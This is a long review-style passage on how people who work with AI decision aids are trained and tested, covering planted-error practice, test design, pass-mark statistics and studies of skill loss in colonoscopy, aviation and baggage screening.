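| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% |
| People with the AI, after simpler practice | 80.4% |
| After the lessons, with the rules also on screen | 79.9% |

The lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points. This gain is what practice added to written information, because the people without lessons had also read a summary of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The summary included, for example, the AI's accuracy on images with no traffic lights (86%) and on those with one to four (62%).

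People and the AI were about equally accurate, so following the AI more often would have improved people's accuracy little. They must have become better at choosing when to follow it or at reading blurred photographs. They were not tested without the AI after the lessons, so it is unclear which skill improved.

The experiment also can't show that the written rules made the difference. In the simpler practice, people judged cases and saw the right answers, but the cases came from a different program and people got no written rules afterward. Their score of 80.4% was neither significantly better than that of people who had no lessons nor significantly worse than that of people who had the full lessons.

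On a second task, the lessons had no effect. People answered multiple-choice knowledge questions with help from GPT-3.5, and scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. Alone, they scored 52.8%, while the model scored 72.9%. Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons added little because the model was so much better than the people, and because its explanations often indicated that it couldn't answer. A rule such as "ignore the AI on this subject" also helps little if someone doesn't know the subject.

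### Practice without the right answers

The trainees in Berlin and those in Mozannar and colleagues' lessons found out which of the aid's outputs were wrong. An experiment with blood cells suggests what may happen when trainees don't find out. In the preprint *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They studied 40 examples and then judged 100 cells, learning the correct answer after each one. For the next 100 cells, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgement instead of the correct answer. They knew that the AI was right about 94% of the time, but not which predictions were wrong. Finally, they took a test with no AI and no feedback.

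The researchers showed three groups the same AI's predictions in different forms. The first group saw probabilities that were less certain than the AI's accuracy justified. The second saw probabilities adjusted to match that accuracy, most of them close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

Accuracy rose by about 3 points in every group between the first phase and the test, from roughly 69% to 72%. Every group used the AI, so the gain may have come from the true answers in the first phase or from practice alone. The displays affected only calibration, meaning how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Participants started out much too confident. Those who saw the cautious probabilities cut their calibration error by about a third (from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect), and the other two groups didn't improve.

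The people who improved had become less sure in general but hadn't learned which cells were difficult, even though the AI's probabilities contained clues. The experiment is only indirect evidence on error practice, since nobody had to catch the AI's mistakes. But it fits the view that trainees who watch an AI's output without learning the correct answers pick up a general level of confidence, and little that would help them with a particular case.

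### Making people check without planting errors

In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) proposes that an aid's errors teach people mainly by making them check the evidence. If so, other ways of getting them to check should work too. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it contains simulations but no data from people.

The theory starts with how reliable a person believes the aid to be:

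perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + outputs seen to be right) ÷ (κ + outputs seen)

Here κ (kappa) is the weight the person gives to what she was told, measured in cases. Suppose a trainer tells a radiographer that an aid is right 80% of the time, and she gives this as much weight as ten cases of her own. If she then sees 20 correct outputs, her estimate rises to (8 + 20) ÷ 30, or 93%. If 4 of the 20 are wrong, it stays at (8 + 16) ÷ 30, or 80%. On this account, a warning wears off unless the person sees errors that confirm it, which may be one reason warnings alone did so little in Berlin.

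The less reliable the aid seems, the more likely an operator is to check its answers. Each check strengthens her memory of the rule she used, while reading the right answer without checking first strengthens it only slightly. The memory fades over time, but it lasts longer if the checks were spread over several sessions.

Some tasks make trainees check the aid's answer because they can't be completed by copying it. Trattner gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, when the only trial was in trained athletes. A trainee could simply repeat the AI assistant's correct answer that the evidence is insufficient. But if the trainer asks which change to the trial would alter that answer, the trainee has to notice for herself that the trial studied the wrong people. With a chest X-ray that the aid marks "clear", a trainer could ask what would have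 to look different for the aid's answer to change to "refer".

Trattner simulated practice with each kind of assistant and task, followed by an unaided test 90 days later.

| Practice | Claims checked | Median gain in later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is always right | 16% | (comparison) |
| Assistant is said to make errors but makes none | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Assistant makes errors as often as stated | 57% | 3.6 points |
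| Assistant is always right, but the task forces a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

The order of the rows follows from the theory's assumptions, and the size of the gains depends heavily on the values chosen for the simulation. For example, the gain from forced checks was mostly between 1 and 14 points.

The theory assumes that people learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. If so, planted errors add nothing once the task forces people to check. But planted errors would still help if doubt also makes people look harder. The Berlin results give some support to this second possibility, because people could open every reading and still not take it in. Trattner acknowledges this possibility and notes that it might be hard to tell the two apart in an experiment because the predicted difference is small.

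### Choosing the errors

None of these studies varies the number of errors in practice and then measures who catches the aid's later mistakes. In Berlin, one false diagnosis or two missed alarms was enough to make people check more. Learning to recognise the aid's errors probably takes several examples of each kind. This is the only good reason for the chest X-ray programme described earlier to include 45 wrong outputs in its practice sessions, since a handful would be enough just to make radiographers more careful.

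More errors also make people less willing to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

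Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. People therefore bid too little for the good tool and reacted only weakly to the difference between a good tool and a poor one. But they had to write their own instructions for the AI, and may have doubted their ability to do so. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, so it can't show whether seeing more errors made anyone better at spotting them.

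Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the AI failed on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. They expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, but the difference in bids (23 cents against 25) could have been due to chance. This gives trainers some reassurance that showing an aid's silliest mistakes won't destroy trainees' trust in it, but it doesn't settle how obvious the errors should be. In Berlin, the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnoses, so anyone who checked carefully could find the error. Starting with clear errors and moving on to subtle ones seems sensible, because a trainee who checks and finds nothing may conclude that checking is pointless.

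Trainees also need to hear what the errors have in common. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, people looked at an AI's failures and wrote their own descriptions of where it went wrong. Only half of the descriptions were accurate. The people who wrote accurate ones did better afterwards, though they may have been more able to begin with. If trainees have to work out the pattern alone, many will probably get it wrong.

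Having trainees answer before they see the advice may reduce over-reliance, but it may not be enough for them to learn. Trattner cites three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) on judging the nutrients in meals. People who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. Participants did learn from a correct explanation given after their own answer. So in practice sessions, the trainer should give the explanation after the trainee has answered, whether or not the aid was right.

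Operators could still learn to distrust the aid in general without learning to tell when it is wrong. A trainer can guard against this by matching each kind of error with similar-looking cases in which the aid is right. In the invented set below, a nurse practises with an alert system on 36 patients.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12 patients getting worse | 6 false alerts |
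| No alert | 12 stable patients | 6 patients getting worse |

All six false alerts come from a low oxygen reading caused by a loose finger sensor, which shows up as a ragged pulse trace. Six of the correct alerts also involve low oxygen, but with a clean trace. The nurse therefore has to learn to check the trace to reject only the false alerts, because ignoring every low-oxygen alert would mean rejecting six correct ones too. In the six patients the system missed, nobody had recorded a breathing rate for several hours. The same is true of six of the stable patients, so she has to count the breaths of everyone with a gap in the chart to tell who is in danger.

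The system is wrong on a third of these patients, far more often than it would be on the ward. The trainer could therefore finish with about 20 patients on whom the system is always right, and watch whether the nurse keeps reading the charts and still accepts good alerts. In the Berlin study, people who had seen one failure were still checking almost everything after 20 correct diagnoses.

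## What should the final test contain?

A final test should put the operator in four situations: the aid is off, the aid is right, the aid is wrong, and the aid stops working while she is using it. The chest X-ray programme described earlier covers all but the last.

A single overall score would hide most of the differences between these conditions, because people who do well in one may do badly in another. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an art-judging experiment in which participants averaged 51.2% correct on five cases on their own, but only 34.0% with misleading AI advice. Those who did better on these five cases tended to do worse on the 19 where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42), probably in some cases because they resisted AI advice in general.

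*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect output separately, because the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether people were right to overrule the aid. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

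### The four conditions

| Condition | What the operator faces | What her score shows |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The aid is off from the start, and she knows it | Whether she can do the task herself |
| Aid right | Correct advice, some of it contradicting her first impression | Whether she accepts help when she needs it |
| Aid wrong | False alerts, wrong classifications and missed cases | Whether she catches the aid's errors |
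| Aid suddenly unavailable | The aid stops partway through a run of cases | Whether she notices and can take over |

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) used all four in a process-control simulation. A control group diagnosed faults without an aid. Everyone else had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials and then, without warning, either gave wrong advice or disappeared.

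While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, and had a lower workload. Losing the aid and getting wrong advice from it each undid some of this benefit, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who lost the aid took longer and became only modestly less accurate. This makes sense, because an operator who sees that the aid has gone knows she has to do the work herself, while wrong advice gives her no such signal. A hospital that rehearses computer outages but never plants wrong advice is therefore testing its staff only on the less harmful failure.

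The aid-wrong condition should include both false alarms and misses, because an examiner can't assume that either kind of error matters less. Wickens and colleagues note that in earlier research on alerting systems, false alarms caused more trouble than misses. But *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* describes a simulated baggage-screening task with a 95% reliable aid, in which false alarms did no more harm than misses.

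Losing the aid halfway through also differs from starting without it. If a ward's alert system loses its connection and the screen just stays blank, a nurse may assume that no patient needs attention. An examiner could cut the connection during a run of 30 patients, then record how long the nurse takes to notice and whether she goes back to the patients the system never processed. The nurse also needs to know what the system had already done. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* used an air traffic control simulation with a log of every action by the student or the automation, and a similar log would help the nurse take over.

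The takeover, when operators work without the aid, has to last long enough to measure their performance. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, the researchers removed the aid for the last two trials. People who had used a more transparent version of the aid got 50% right, compared with 39% for the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. With two trials, one person can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so examiners can use this design to compare groups but not to pass or fail individuals fairly.

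All four conditions need some hard cases, because a test can't show who uses help well if everyone can do the task without it. In an experiment in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid improved people's accuracy on difficult tasks but made no detectable difference on easy ones.

### Does skill at the task protect against wrong advice?

The veterans in the mammography experiment resisted wrong advice better than the newcomers, and several other studies support the idea that skill helps. But none of this evidence gives an employer much reason to skip testing senior staff on cases where the aid is wrong.

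Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each participant received three X-ray examinations from a set of 21 of the hand and arm. They answered first without help, then after seeing a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the AI, and again after seeing its diagnosis and confidence. The AI's diagnosis was correct for only 12 of the 21 examinations.

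| | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

The qualified radiographers lost less than half as much from wrong advice as the students did, and gained slightly more from right advice. They also reported changing their minds less often after the AI's diagnosis (19.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the students). These results suggest they were better at choosing when to follow the AI, rather than just ignoring it.

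The evidence is weak, though. The two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition. The percentages are averages across examinations, and pooling all the decisions instead gives falls of about 6 points for students and 4 for qualified radiographers. Most participants used a phone or a home computer, not a hospital workstation.

The table also shows why an examiner needs cases of similar difficulty for right and wrong AI advice. Before seeing any AI output, both groups did better on the examinations that the AI would get wrong. The qualified radiographers therefore finished with almost the same accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong, and anyone who saw only their final answers would think wrong advice had done no harm. To avoid this, an examiner can give each case to half the candidates with right advice and to the other half with wrong advice.

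In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each read four children's records, two of them with an AI tool that marked relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. The clinicians made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

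The second figure comes from only ten decisions. Trainees got none of four right, while clinicians who had completed their medical training got four of six. When the suggestion was right, the trainees did slightly better (11 of 16, compared with 9 of 16), which may mean that some of the trained clinicians rejected good advice. All the wrong suggestions concerned two children, and the record for one of them still contained, by mistake, a sentence saying the child had autism.

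"Training" in both studies means professional training. Rainey and colleagues describe no training on the AI for either group, and none of the clinicians in the autism study knew the tool or had any formal education in AI. Leroy and colleagues nonetheless recommend AI literacy training, which may be a good idea, but their results can't show that it works because nobody in the study had it.

An experiment with programmers separates skill at the task from experience with AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code itself, so participants were approving its work instead of taking its advice. On two of the tasks, the code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. In a billing task, for example, the code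 ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill. Using agents often is also different from being trained in how they fail, because someone who has delegated hundreds of tasks may never have found out which results were wrong. So the study suggests that an employer shouldn't accept experience with a tool in place of a test, but it doesn't show that lessons on the tool's errors would be useless.

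Skilled people may also resist wrong advice by resisting all advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* includes a second experiment with professionals on dermatology cases. Misleading advice lowered their accuracy by 7.1 points, compared with 17.2 points for the non-experts judging art, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. On average, the professionals corrected only 10.0% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right and abandoned 14.9% of their right ones when it was wrong, so what protected them seems to have been mainly a general reluctance to change their answers.

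*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams that were better at answering questions weren't better at using AI to answer them.

Senior staff should take the whole test. They will probably do better than juniors when the aid is wrong, but the examiner should look closely at how they respond when the aid is right and they are wrong.

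### Scoring actions as well as judgements

An operator can diagnose a patient correctly and still choose the wrong next step. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each included an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either right or deliberately wrong. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a next step: annual screening, a short-term follow-up scan, more imaging or a biopsy.

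When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents who had classified the case correctly still chose a next step that fitted the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They would have got full marks on a test that scored only the classification. With a real patient, a radiologist could recognise a likely cancer but not order a biopsy.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees often think independently when they classify a case but defer to the AI when they decide what to do. They report that the opposite mismatch, a wrong classification followed by the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, but their totals contradict this figure. When given wrong estimates, residents classified 93 of 150 cases correctly and chose the right next step in 101. If 18 of the 93 had the wrong next step, at most 75 cases had both right. That leaves at least 26 cases, or 17%, with the right next step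 after a wrong classification.

Scoring only the next step would also be misleading. Early-stage residents with a correct AI estimate chose the right next step in 23 of 25 cancer cases but classified only 11 of them correctly. Many were probably following the AI's number without recognising the cancer themselves. An examiner who saw only their biopsy requests would think they were ready to work alone.

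The study has no cases without AI, which limits the conclusions we can draw about harm. Early-stage residents chose the right next step 77.3% of the time when the AI's estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. As in the Pakistani trial with planted errors, part of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. The advanced residents' accuracy barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%). They had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, which is again professional training rather than training on the AI.

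Operators can also recognise an error without fixing it. In the programming experiment, participants identified the hidden defect in 30 tasks through checks aimed at the requirements, but failed to repair it in four of them. A test for a nurse could therefore ask her to assess the patient, then score the orders she enters and how soon she enters them.

### How many errors does a pass mark need?

A candidate who catches all ten seeded errors in her test may still miss a quarter of the aid's errors at work.

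If an operator misses a share p of the aid's errors, her chance of catching all n of them in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who misses 26% will catch all ten about one time in twenty, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. Statisticians usually treat a result that unlikely as the limit of what is plausible, so the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% bound.

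| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

To show with 95% confidence that an operator misses fewer than 5% of the AI's errors, an examiner needs a test with 59 errors, all of which the operator must catch. If the examiner allows one miss, the test needs 93 errors.

Such a strict test would also fail many good operators. Someone who misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row, so about seven in ten operators this good would fail. The test would be long too. If 30% of the outputs are wrong, as in the chest X-ray test described earlier, 59 errors require about 197 images, or six hours at the same pace. At the 5% error rate of daily use, it would take 1,180 images and about 35 hours.

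Few people would come near this standard anyway. The programmers left about 60% of the hidden defects unfixed. Short tests are more useful for finding people who clearly aren't ready. A candidate who misses five out of ten errors almost certainly has a true miss rate above 22%, so an employer can reasonably send her back to practice without another day of testing.

The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors are a fair sample of those the operator will meet at work. The proportion of hidden defects that programmers fixed varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an examiner could get almost any pass rate he wanted by choosing which errors to include. He should take the errors from records of the aid's real mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, then add extra examples of any rare but dangerous kind and score those separately.

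An employer can get more precise results by pooling operators. The pooled results can show whether the course works, but not whether a particular operator is safe. For example, if 30 nurses each face ten errors, the hospital has 300 results. If the nurses miss 15 errors in total, or 5%, then 15 nurses may have missed one each, or three nurses may have missed five each and the rest none.

The errors should also vary from nurse to nurse. If all 30 nurses get the same ten errors, the hospital learns how its staff handle those ten but little about how they handle others. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) makes the same point about research, where adding more answers can't fully make up for having too few distinct items.

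To learn more about one person, the employer can test her repeatedly. Ten new errors every two months add up to 60 in a year, and the examiner could collect some of them during daily work. Adding up the results makes sense only if neither she nor the aid has changed much. The count should start again after a software update that changes the aid's errors.

### When candidates expect a trap

Candidates who know that a test contains planted errors will probably look harder than they do at work. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51.4% after they saw their results. One participant, who had unexpectedly failed a task, decided that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully.

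Participants may have learned what kind of mistake to look for, as well as becoming more suspicious. About 92% of them checked more than the required minimum in the first round and about 91% did in the second, but their checks were better aimed the second time. Similarly, if a candidate's score improves during the test, an examiner can't be sure whether she has become more skilled or only more wary.

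Asking candidates how well they did won't solve the problem. Programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a hidden defect.

The most realistic measure is how someone responds to the aid's first error after a long run of good advice, as in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues. An examiner can surprise each candidate only once, but can still compare how a group handles the first error and later ones. If 12 of 30 nurses catch the first planted error and 26 catch the fifth, the later result shows what they can do when alert, but the first is a better guide to how they will perform on an ordinary shift.

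The position of the errors may also matter. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants some tasks in which the automatic checks failed and exposed the agent's mistake. When the very next task had a hidden defect, participants fixed it 12 times out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it once out of 11. Only six people contributed to that last result, and it conflicts with the Berlin experiment, in which students kept checking after 20 correct diagnoses. Until someone settles the question, an examiner should spread the errors out and place some after long runs of correct advice.

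He can reduce the distortion further by telling candidates that the aid may be wrong without telling them how often. Some blocks of the test could contain no wrong advice. The chest X-ray programme's separate pass mark for cases where the aid is right also helps, because anyone who assumes every output is wrong will fail.

Tests should also include the job's other demands. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that competing tasks can make even experts complacent. If a nurse normally answers phones and gives out medicine while watching for alerts, a test in a quiet room will make her look safer than she is.

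### Testing again after a week or two

People can do well at the end of a course and forget much of it soon afterwards. Trattner cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better in mathematics practice, but then did worse without it than students who had never had it. A tutor that guided students through the work largely avoided this.

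In a working paper revised in September 2026, Trattner proposes a protocol for measuring what people keep from practice with AI. It concerns people checking whether claims are true, but a hospital could adapt it for an aid that reads scans. It has five steps:

1. **Baseline:** everyone judges a set of claims without AI.
2. **Randomised practice:** participants go at random into four groups. One sees the AI's verdict straight away. Another sees the evidence and records a judgement before seeing the verdict. A third practises without AI, and a fourth does something unrelated for the same length of time.
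3. **Immediate probe:** the groups that practised with AI judge new claims, with the AI available on a random selection of them.
4. **Delayed test:** after an interval such as 7 to 14 days, everyone judges another set of new claims without AI.
5. **Debriefing:** the researchers give participants reliable corrections and information about the sources.

The protocol produces two main results:

- transfer effect = delayed score after one kind of practice − delayed score after another
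- tool-removal cost = immediate score with the AI − immediate score without it

Despite its name, the tool-removal cost measures how much the tool helps at the time of the test, not how much skill the operator has lost. An operator who has learned a great deal can still have a high tool-removal cost.

In an invented example from Trattner, having the AI available adds 20 points immediately after practice. On the delayed test, people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no extra practice. The course with AI could therefore look useful, with a 10-point gain, in a study that compared it only with no extra practice, or pointless in a study that compared it only with practice without AI.

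Operators will go back to using the aid, so their delayed test would need to include cases with the aid as well as the no-aid condition. Trattner recommends varying whether the AI is right when a study is meant to measure error detection, and reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately. A hospital could add a few cases with right advice and a few with wrong advice to the delayed test, using images that none of the operators have seen before.

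Trattner reports only an earlier study that covered parts of the protocol, not a full trial. That study randomly assigned 552 American adults to see the AI's answer first, see the evidence first, or practise with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new health claims without an AI answer. Seeing the evidence first showed no advantage over seeing the answer first, and the estimate slightly favoured the answer-first group.

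In the test immediately after practice, people who had practised with the answer first scored 88.6% with the AI and 69.2% without it. Those who had seen the evidence first scored 92.1% and 64.3%. But the AI was always available for the first four claims and never for the last four, so tiredness or practice may account for part of the difference between scores with and without it. The study also had no group without extra practice, so it couldn't measure how much people learned overall. Because the AI's answers were always correct, the study couldn't test whether people would catch a wrong one.

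## Does the training last once the tool is in daily use?

A radiographer who passes her final test in January may no longer be competent in December, even if she has used the aid every working day. Her ability to read X-rays without it may have faded. After months of correct advice, she may have stopped checking it. Or a software update may have changed which mistakes the aid makes.

### Endoscopists in Poland

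The best-known evidence that unaided skill can fade comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI aid marks possible ones on the video. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

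Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after it arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, while staff were getting used to it.

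| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With an adenoma or cancer found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later rate was 22.4%, according to the published counts. The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2025) cites an earlier report of the study, which put that rate at 22.1%.

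The patients changed too. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it, because endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. After the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or over, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They couldn't adjust fully for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

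Workload is a harder problem. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity for people on waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that nobody recorded. The endoscopists may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent searching the bowel. (They weren't necessarily twice as busy, as some of the extra examinations presumably replaced screening ones.)

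The last column of the table also raises doubts, because even with the AI on, endoscopists found adenomas less often than before it was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. They may have lost skill, with the AI making up for about half of the loss. But a change in patients or pace that lowered detection whether or not the AI was on would produce the same pattern.

Much of the fall also came from a few people. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the larger falls at centres with high initial rates could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

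Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. She also notes that the overall detection rate without AI was 25.7%, well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American endoscopists.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of ability. There was no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found advanced adenomas at almost the same rate in both periods, and cancers in 6 patients before and 8 after, though these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

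### Later studies

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

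| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance without AI changed significantly. For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This rules out a fall as steep as the Polish one (0.69), but is still consistent with a drop from 28% to about 23%. The measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists were missing. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

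The two studies also differ in that the Norwegians had stopped using the AI altogether, while the Poles were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once people stop using the AI. If so, a hospital that uses an aid every day could still see that harm during an outage, because its staff, like the Poles, would still be regular users.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates seemed to improve. But improvement from experience or other causes could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers say that studies of deskilling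 differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow a firm conclusion. In a reply to letters in the journal, Budzyń and colleagues also called their own study "hypothesis-generating".

One of those letters came from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also under the title *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. In their view, this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI turned off.

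Practising without the AI can leave more patients with undetected adenomas. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of 139 US veterans' facilities. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at those that received AI and fell slightly at the rest. If a facility with a similar gain switched its AI off for one colonoscopy in twenty, about two more patients in every 1,000 would leave with all their adenomas undetected. The practice may still be worthwhile if staff would otherwise do much worse in an outage, but the study didn't measure how they performed without the AI. About three quarters of the endoscopists surveyed used it in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, so they had few chances to practise without it.

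### What pilots forget

Airlines have dealt with skills fading under automation for much longer than hospitals have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

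Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they measured what pilots could still do, not how fast they had lost other skills. Even so, people often cite the study as evidence that different skills fade at different rates. Hand-flying skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and those with less recent practice flew it less accurately.

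The comparison with pilots is discouraging for people who use decision aids, because reading an X-ray or noticing that an alert contradicts a patient's chart is more like the cognitive tasks that gave the pilots trouble than like steering. A hospital's refresher test should therefore focus on finding and interpreting the evidence, which matters much more than remembering which buttons to press.

### Planting weapons in real luggage

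An operator can stop using a skill that she still has. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same laboratory showed that people had become readier to answer "no", not worse at seeing the tools. An accurate aid may have a similar effect, because its errors are also rare.

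Airports use threat image projection to counter this. While a screener is working, the machine occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. After she reports a threat or passes the bag, a message tells her that the image was projected and whether she caught it. She then checks the bag again without the projection.

A screener's basic score is the share of projected threats she reports. In an invented example, a screener sees 600 bags a shift, six of which show a projected threat. She catches five of the six on Monday, which is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. After 20 shifts she has caught 102 of 120, and the range has narrowed to 78% to 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, found that the scores can be reliable enough to judge individuals, but only with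 a large image library and results collected over a long period. A supervisor also needs to know how often the screener stops bags that contain no threat, projected or real.

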